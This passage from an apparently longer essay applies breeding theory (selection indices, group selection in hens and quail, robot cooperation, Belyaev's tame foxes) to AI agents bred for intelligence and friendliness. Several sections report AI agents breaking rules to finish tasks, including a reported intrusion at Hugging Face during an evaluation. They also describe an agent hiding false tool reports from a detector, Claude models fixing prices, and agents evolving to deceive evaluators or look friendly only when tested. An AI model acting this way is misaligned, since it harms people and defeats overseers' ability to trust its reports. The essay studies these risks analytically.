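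The warning about human survival depends on the assumption that self-directed AIs do harm. But an AI that spends all its earnings on copying itself isn't necessarily harmful, and neither is one that is selfish in Hendrycks's sense. If most self-directed AIs are harmless, humans need few helpers or none. Nobody has measured how much harm self-directed AIs do on average.

Nobody has measured the other parameters well either. Lo and Zhao point out that there is no record of failures that wipe out every AI instance except those humans restore, so *p* is close to a guess. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

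The model doesn't include intelligence as a variable, and it counts a larger AI as several instances. Greater ability could raise or lower the share of instances that help humans. With 95% accuracy and no self-restoration, 15% of instances help. If more intelligent AIs could help using half the resources, but could also restore themselves 10% as much as humans restore them, the share would rise to 24%. If their self-restoration reached 20% instead, the share would fall to 13%. The model therefore doesn't predict whether selecting for intelligence makes AIs more or less helpful. That depends on which abilities improve fastest and whether people get better at judging AIs as the AIs improve.

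### Finishing the task or keeping the rule

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a narrower choice, in which an agent can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task, such as not sending a confidential document to someone who asks for it urgently. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the instances that chose it leave copies.

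Suppose that in 80% of generations only the instances that complete the task succeed, and in the other 20% only those that keep the rule do. A lineage whose instances all choose the task dies out the first time the rule is required, which happens in the fifth generation on average. In the lineage that grows fastest, 80% of instances choose the task and 20% choose the rule. Each instance then succeeds 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), less than the 80% it would achieve by always choosing the task, but the lineage survives.

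This works because every instance faces the same judgment in the same generation. If each customer judged one instance separately, a lineage that always chose the task would grow fastest. If all instances face the same judgment in half of the generations, the best share for the task is 88%. It is unclear which of these cases is closest to real AI markets.

An intelligence ranking resembles what Brennan and colleagues call a sandbox, where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Selection there favours agents that always put the task before the rule, whatever they valued at the start. But their model covers only situations in which the two conflict. A test on which breaking rules never earns points would not push agents towards breaking them, so a breeder can reduce this danger by choosing the questions carefully.

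Brennan and colleagues use this model to interpret the break-in at Hugging Face. It happened during an evaluation in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks with a single measure of success. The intended route to success was closed for 30% to 40% of the targets, and about 700 agents took part in the intrusion. The incident is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has established how the agents acquired this behaviour.

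The model also covers agents that learn a rule from experience and then move to a sandbox. In each situation, these agents choose an action roughly in proportion to how often it has paid off there before. The table is for the case where humans never reward breaking the rule, the sandbox always rewards breaking it, and an evaluator checks one instance each time the situation comes up.

| Times the agents met the situation among humans | Times in the sandbox before half the instances break the rule | Times in the sandbox before a first violation is more likely than not |
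|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Longer experience among humans does much more to preserve an agent's general habit than to prevent the first violation. With 100 instances to check each time instead of one, the 37 in the bottom row drops to 4. If agents also forget, with each new experience replacing a tenth of what they have learned, half of the instances break the rule after at most seven rounds in the sandbox, however long they spent among humans. A built-in prohibition can't wear away like this, but it also can't change if the rule turns out to be wrong.

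Giving agents fixed weights for the task and the rule doesn't solve the problem, because any agent that gives the task some weight will almost certainly break the rule once the task is valuable enough, even if humans would never approve.

The agents in this model are equally capable of completing the task and keeping the rule, so the loss of good conduct in the sandbox doesn't come from greater intelligence. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, and the results suggested that both memory and the training target matter. But they say this doesn't establish the same for deployed language models.

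### AIs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) drops the assumption that offspring resemble their parents. In its model, each AI designs its successors, which may have little in common with it. An AI's fitness is the amount of computing power humans give its successors.

Average fitness need not rise here. An AI might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and humans can only choose among the designs they receive. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and at least a fixed share of every AI's offspring, such as 1%, are "locked" copies. These copies have the same fitness as their parent and only ever copy themselves, so they preserve each improvement even if all the other offspring are failures.

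Harris then supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. If capability can contribute up to 8 points and deception up to 2, the population's fitness approaches 10 points under the same two conditions. An AI can reach 10 only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible, so selection for apparent usefulness produces both capability and deception.

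This result assumes that capability and deception are independent, so that an AI can have any amount of either, and deceptive AIs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. The assumption simplifies the proof, but nobody has tested it. If deception took effort away from real work, selection might produce less of it. If the same skills improved both capability and deception, deception could increase even without a separate reward. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, designs that combine code from several lineages, and AIs that change their plans in response to what people do.

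Because the danger comes from people's judgment, Harris tentatively recommends automatic tests with objective criteria. These tests wouldn't reward AIs for fooling human evaluators, but AIs could still exploit flaws in them. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that hid its false tool reports fooled an automatic detector.

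## Can intelligence and friendliness be selected together?

A breeder who wants agents that are both intelligent and friendly to humans can test for both traits and rank the agents on a combined score. Plant and animal breeders call such a score a selection index. The standard method for choosing its weights comes from Smith in 1936 and Hazel in 1943, according to *Integrating multivariate selection indices with weighted rank aggregation*. For two traits, the simplest index is

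$$I = x + w\,y$$

where *x* is the intelligence score, *y* is the friendliness score and *w* is the weight on friendliness. With a weight of 0.5, ten extra points of friendliness help an agent as much as five extra points of intelligence.

*Improvement of non-key traits in radiata pine breeding programme* gives a general formula for the response of each trait to selection on an index. For these two traits it becomes

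$$R_x = \frac{i\,(G_{xx} + w\,G_{xy})}{\sigma_I} \qquad R_y = \frac{i\,(G_{xy} + w\,G_{yy})}{\sigma_I}$$

- R_x and R_y are the changes in average intelligence and friendliness over one generation.
- i is the selection intensity, 1.4 when the breeder copies the top 20%.
- G_xx and G_yy are the inherited parts of the variance in each trait.
- G_xy is the inherited covariance between the two traits.
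- σ_I is the standard deviation of the index.

In the earlier example, both traits have a standard deviation of 10 points and a heritability of 0.5, and their genetic correlation is −0.3. Each trait's inherited variance is 0.5 × 10² = 50, and the inherited covariance is −0.3 × 50 = −15. If the traits are correlated only through inheritance, the variance of the index is 100 + 100*w*² − 30*w*. A weight of 0.3 makes this variance 100, so σ_I is 10. Intelligence rises by 1.4 × (50 − 4.5)/10 = 6.4 points, and friendliness changes by 1.4 × (−15 + 15)/10 = 0.

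| Weight on friendliness | Intelligence, change per generation | Friendliness to humans, change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7.0 | −2.1 |
| 0.3 | +6.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| 1 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| 2 | +1.3 | +5.7 |

Nobody has run this experiment. The table's figures come from the formula and the example's invented numbers. With the example's moderate conflict between the two traits, holding friendliness constant reduces the gain in intelligence by only 9%, because many agents that score well are also friendly enough. In this example the share of the gain lost equals the square of the genetic correlation, so it would be 25% at −0.5 and 64% at −0.8. At −1 the breeder couldn't raise intelligence at all without losing friendliness.

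The Smith–Hazel method finds the weights that best serve whatever the breeder values. It calculates them as

$$b = P^{-1} G\,v$$

where *b* lists the weights, *v* lists how much the breeder values each trait, and *P* and *G* are tables of the variances and covariances of the scores and of their inherited parts. If the breeder in the example values only intelligence, the method doesn't ignore friendliness. It gives friendliness a weight of about −0.16 relative to intelligence, because in this population an unfriendly agent's high score is slightly more likely to be inherited and slightly less likely to be luck. The penalty raises the gain in intelligence from 7.0 points to 7.1 and increases the loss of friendliness from 2.1 points to 3.1. A program that chose the weights automatically could therefore select against friendliness although nobody had asked it to.

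The right weight also changes as selection changes the correlation. If the correlation fell to −0.77, as it did in the invented example of prompts that told agents to persist, selecting on an index that still used a weight of 0.3 would lower friendliness by about 3.5 points a generation.

### When the friendliness score is wrong

All these figures describe the friendliness score, and agents can score well by looking friendly. Suppose half of the inherited variation in the score comes from a real disposition to help people, and half from skill at appearing helpful in tests. Suppose also that more intelligent agents tend to be a little better at appearing helpful (a genetic correlation of +0.14) but have less of the real disposition (−0.57). The overall correlation is still −0.3, so the breeder's data look the same as before.

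| Weight on friendliness | Friendliness score | Part from real disposition | Part from appearing helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.10 | −2.80 | +0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −1.75 | +1.75 |
| 1 | +3.76 | +0.54 | +3.22 |

With a weight of 0.3, measured friendliness stays steady for ten generations while the real disposition falls by 17.5 points. Equal weights at least stop the decline, but about six-sevenths of the apparent improvement comes from agents getting better at acting friendly. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and it affects the measure the breeder relies on for safety.

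A second friendliness test, built differently and never used for ranking, could reveal whether agents are learning to satisfy the test that ranks them. They probably are if their scores stay level on the ranking test but fall on the second one. This comparison fails if the skill of appearing helpful carries over between the tests, as it could for an agent that recognises tests in general.

Another difficulty would remain even with better questions. Once friendliness counts in the ranking, helping during the test makes an agent more likely to be copied, so the test can't easily distinguish agents that would help people anyway from agents that help only when it gets them copied.

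### Minimum standards

A breeder can set a minimum standard of friendliness, remove every agent below it and rank the rest by intelligence, instead of adding the scores together. The table compares calculated results for the two methods in the same example. The breeder copies 20% of all the agents in every case, and the scores follow bell curves.

| Rule | Intelligence | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
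| Index with a weight of 0.3 | +6.4 | 0 |
| Remove the least friendly 17% | +5.9 | 0 |
| Index with a weight of 0.8 | +4.5 | +3.0 |
| Remove every agent of below-average friendliness | +3.5 | +3.0 |

Selecting agents by the index yields more intelligence for the same friendliness than setting a minimum standard for friendliness. Under a minimum standard, very intelligent agents that narrowly fail are rejected, and agents that pass by a wide margin get no extra credit.

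But an index lets intelligence make up for almost any fault. Consider an agent 20 points above average in intelligence and 30 points below average in friendliness. Fewer than one agent in 700 is that unfriendly. With a weight of 0.3 on friendliness, its index is still 20 − 9 = 11 points above average, so the breeder, who copies every agent above 8.4, copies it. If one malicious agent could do enormous damage, using the standard to exclude it is worth losing half a point of intelligence per generation.

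A fixed standard also has more effect when more agents fail it. Suppose the breeder requires agents in every generation to reach the founders' average friendliness. Friendliness rises at first, but the standard has less effect as more agents pass, and friendliness levels off when about 17% still fail. If the correlation between friendliness and intelligence then gets worse, friendliness begins to fall, more agents fail, and the standard has more effect again. The breeder doesn't need to know the correlation, whereas a fixed index weight is right for only one value of it. But the standard depends just as heavily on the friendliness test, which agents can pass by pretending to be friendly.

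### Hens ranked by the cage

A breeder could also select for friendliness towards other agents by measuring its effects rather than the disposition itself. Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the injuries. A hen may also lay more eggs by harming her cage mates, and a breeder who ranks hens by their individual egg counts can't detect that harm.

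*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982. Muir kept each family of White Leghorns together in a cage and selected or rejected the family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and average survival rose from 169 days to 348. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation. The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 a year to 237, mostly because hens lived longer. Survival doubled, while the daily rate of laying rose only from 52% to 68%.

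The selected hens in shared cages survived about as well as unselected hens living alone, which had a death rate of 9.1%. Muir didn't keep unselected hens in shared cages as a control for year-to-year variation in deaths, but that variation is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Ranking individual hens had the opposite effect. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a comparison of individual and group selection that started from the same stock. The individually selected hens pecked one another's feathers extensively, more of them died, and their annual egg production fell, even though the breeders had selected for eggs. The hens selected by group had nearly perfect plumage.

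Experiments with quail help explain why the effect is so large. In cages of 16, a quail's genes affect its own weight and that of 15 others. Muir and colleagues estimated the inherited variance of a bird's effect on itself at 24.6 and of its effect on each cage mate at only 1.04. The smaller effect applies 15 times over, however, which multiplies its variance by 225. Including a covariance of −1.2 between the two effects, the total inherited variance is

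$$24.6 + 2 \times 15 \times (-1.2) + 15^2 \times 1.04 \approx 223$$

This is nine times the variance of the direct effect. It also exceeds the variance in the birds' weights, about 165 on the same estimates, so the population can change faster than the visible differences between individuals suggest. Similarly, an AI agent that works in a large team could have small effects on each colleague that together matter more than its own output.

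*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier quail experiment that tested what happens when breeders ignore a bird's effect on its cage mates. Researchers selected one line for each bird's total effect on weight, including its effect on cage mates, and that line gained about half a gram per hatch over 23 cycles. They selected another line only for the direct effect. Its weight didn't increase, and more of its birds died.

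Breeders can get much of the benefit just by housing relatives together. Muir and colleagues ranked quail by the same statistical method in two populations, but housed the birds with half-siblings in one and with unrelated birds in the other. Weight rose by 1.30 grams a cycle among the half-siblings and by 0.13 grams among the unrelated birds. Deaths were also lower among the half-siblings, at 6.6% compared with 8.5%. The method ranks each bird partly on its relatives' results, so when relatives share a cage, the ranking also reflects how the whole cage did.

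Selecting whole families leaves fewer families as parents and increases inbreeding. In a population of AI agents, selecting whole teams would similarly leave fewer lineages and increase drift and hitchhiking. A breeder can instead use an index that combines individual and group performance. Muir and colleagues calculate that giving the group's performance 20% of the weight would achieve nearly the best possible response.

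### Robots that share or keep their food

With simulated robots, researchers can set how much each action harms or benefits each robot, and so test exactly when selection favours helping. They can't do this for pecking in hens and quail. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009), Waibel, Keller and Floreano evolved 100 teams of ten small simulated robots for 300 generations. A robot could push a small token to a wall alone, which earned it a point. A large token took two robots to push and earned every team member a point, including those that hadn't helped.

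Pushing a large token brings the team ten points, but the robots that push it gain no advantage over their teammates, who could be collecting small tokens in the meantime. When teams consisted of unrelated robots and the experimenters ranked individuals, the robots came to collect mostly small tokens. They came to collect mostly large ones when the experimenters ranked teams or when every team consisted of copies of one robot. With copies, ranking robots or teams made no difference, because copying any member of a team preserves the same genes.

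Waibel and colleagues first gave five points each to only the two robots that moved a large token, and unrelated robots learned to cooperate even though they were ranked individually. After 300 generations, the researchers gave every team member one point instead. The total reward was the same, but this change was enough to make cooperation collapse, and the teams' performance fell.

Ranking mixed teams preserved cooperation but improved the robots slowly, because good robots were often in bad teams and bad robots in good ones. In the task that required no cooperation, these teams did worst. In an invented example, each helper adds two points to the total of a ten-member team, and half of the agents are helpers. Teams of copies then have either no helpers or ten, and their totals differ by 20 points. If the breeder forms teams at random, nearly nine in ten have between three and seven helpers,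 so their totals differ by at most eight points. These smaller differences make selection between teams weaker.

Team members don't have to be relatives, however. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes an experiment on flour beetles in which selecting randomly formed groups changed population size in both directions, while selecting individuals did not. Relatedness makes ranking groups more efficient, and it can also make helping spread even when groups aren't ranked.

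Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) measured how closely related robots must be for altruism to evolve in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections of a small neural network. A robot that brought food to the wall could keep the reward or give it to the other seven members of its group. The researchers selected robots individually and varied relatedness by changing the number of copies of each robot in a group. In a group with three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third, the chance that two randomly chosen members are copies of the same robot is one in four, so relatedness is 0.25.

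The researchers evolved 20 populations of robots for each combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit. Sharing spread whenever relatedness exceeded the ratio, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and almost disappeared when relatedness was lower. When the two were equal, sharing drifted above its starting level of 50% in some populations and below it in others. The robots couldn't recognise relatives or remember earlier encounters. They shared because their group usually contained copies of themselves.

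The simplest way to breed cooperative teams of AI agents is to build each team from copies of one agent and compare it with teams built from other agents. A mutation that makes agents exploit their teammates then appears in every member and lowers the team's score. If the breeder instead mixes agents from different lineages and ranks them individually, the same mutation can spread.

### Who counts as part of the group?

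Ranking groups rewards agents for treating members of their own group well, but not for being kind to anyone else. A team that fixed prices at its customers' expense, as the Claude models did in the simulated businesses, would therefore do well in a ranking by earnings.

People benefit only if the ranking includes what happens to them. For example, the breeder could subtract the customers' losses from the team's earnings, or rank mixed teams of people and agents by how well the people do. Either method has the advantage of measuring results instead of judging attitudes. Muir could count eggs and dead hens, but a breeder of agents would need a reliable account of the harm to people, and agents could raise their scores by hiding it. Harm that appears years later, or falls on people outside the experiment, wouldn't count.

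### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known attempt to breed animals for friendliness to humans began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started a population of silver foxes in Novosibirsk from 30 males and 100 females. Belyaev believed that tameness mattered most in how an animal would adapt to living with people. Trut (1999) explains in *Early Canid Domestication* that he also expected selection for tameness to change the systems that control hormones and brain chemistry, which would in turn change other traits.

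Experimenters tested each fox by putting a hand into its cage and watching how the fox reacted. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* reports that the breeders first removed fearful and aggressive foxes, then selected for friendly behaviour. Only about 5% of males and 20% of females became parents in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*.

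The friendliest foxes, which the breeders called the elite, sought out people and enjoyed their company. In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut recalls that they made up 2% of the sixth generation and about 70% of the population by 2017. PBS quotes Trut as giving 18% for the tenth generation and 35% for the twentieth. If tameness follows a bell curve and the breeders' definition of "elite" didn't change, average tameness rose by nearly 0.3 standard deviations a generation between the sixth and tenth generations, but only by about 0.05 between the tenth and twentieth. Gains in friendliness seem to have slowed under selection, much as gains in maze learning did in Tryon's rats.

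Selection for tameness also affected a cognitive skill. After 45 years of breeding, researchers tested whether fox kits could use human gestures such as pointing. Kits from the tame line did as well as dog puppies and better than kits from a line not bred for tameness. The breeders had never selected either line for this ability. This correlated response went in the opposite direction from the one in the breeder's example, since selecting for friendliness improved performance on a test.

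The tame foxes weren't necessarily more intelligent. Foxes that aren't afraid of people may simply pay more attention to them. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that some dolphins and seals also seem to understand human gestures, usually after years of close contact with people, so domestication isn't necessary for the skill. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* finds that domestication has changed animals' cognitive capacities only slightly. For AI agents, this evidence suggests at most that friendliness and performance needn't conflict on tasks that involve working with people.

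### What the foxes were like at the start

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes the popular claims that Belyaev turned wild foxes into something like dogs within ten generations and that floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats appeared along with tameness. Biologists call this collection of traits the domestication syndrome.

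Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that fur farmers in eastern Canada had bred since the late 1800s. A Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia in 1928. Photographs and reports show that some of these farm foxes were already unusually friendly. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and the project ended.

Several of the other traits had also appeared in Canada before anyone selected for tameness. Patchy coats occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Both populations were small and had passed through several bottlenecks, so Lord and colleagues argue that chance could explain even large genetic differences between them. They also found no evidence that the tamest of the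 selected foxes were the most likely to have the other traits. A correlated response to selection for tameness would be expected to produce that pattern.

Trut disputed the criticism. In Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she said that more than 90% of farm foxes were very fearful or aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but objects that the critics' criteria are too strict and exclude traits that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome* that there is still too little evidence for a universal set of traits. Even researchers who accept the syndrome disagree about its cause. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes it to disrupted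 reproduction rather than selection for tameness.

Selecting for tameness still made the foxes tamer, which is the result that matters most here. But the breeders made rapid progress because some founders already carried the variants that make a fox friendly, and selection only had to make them common. Trut's figure of under 10% fits this explanation, since a rare trait can still be selected.

### From foxes to AI agents

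Language-model agents probably resemble the farm foxes in this respect. They start with dispositions from human writing and safety training, and different prompts bring out more or less friendly behaviour. A breeder selecting for friendliness to humans could therefore expect quick early gains, then slower ones once the friendliest existing variants have taken over. A population that had already lost all its friendly variants would be more like the otters.

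The foxes are weaker evidence that selection can change what an agent ultimately wants. According to the review of farmed fur animals, domestication mostly changes how easily an animal reacts and leaves its basic motives unchanged. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans, the birds became calmer and explored less but remained as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. Keeping those motives is harmless in a chicken, but an AI agent selected for calm, polite responses might likewise keep whatever aims it had, and some could conflict with people's interests.

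The fox breeders also had an easier trait to measure. They wanted foxes that were comfortable with people, and they could test this directly by putting a hand in the cage. Friendliness matters most when an agent could gain by harming someone and the harm would be hard to detect. A test of good manners reveals little about how the agent would act then. A game that rewards agents for acting at a human's expense would be a better test, but only if the agents couldn't tell that anyone was watching.
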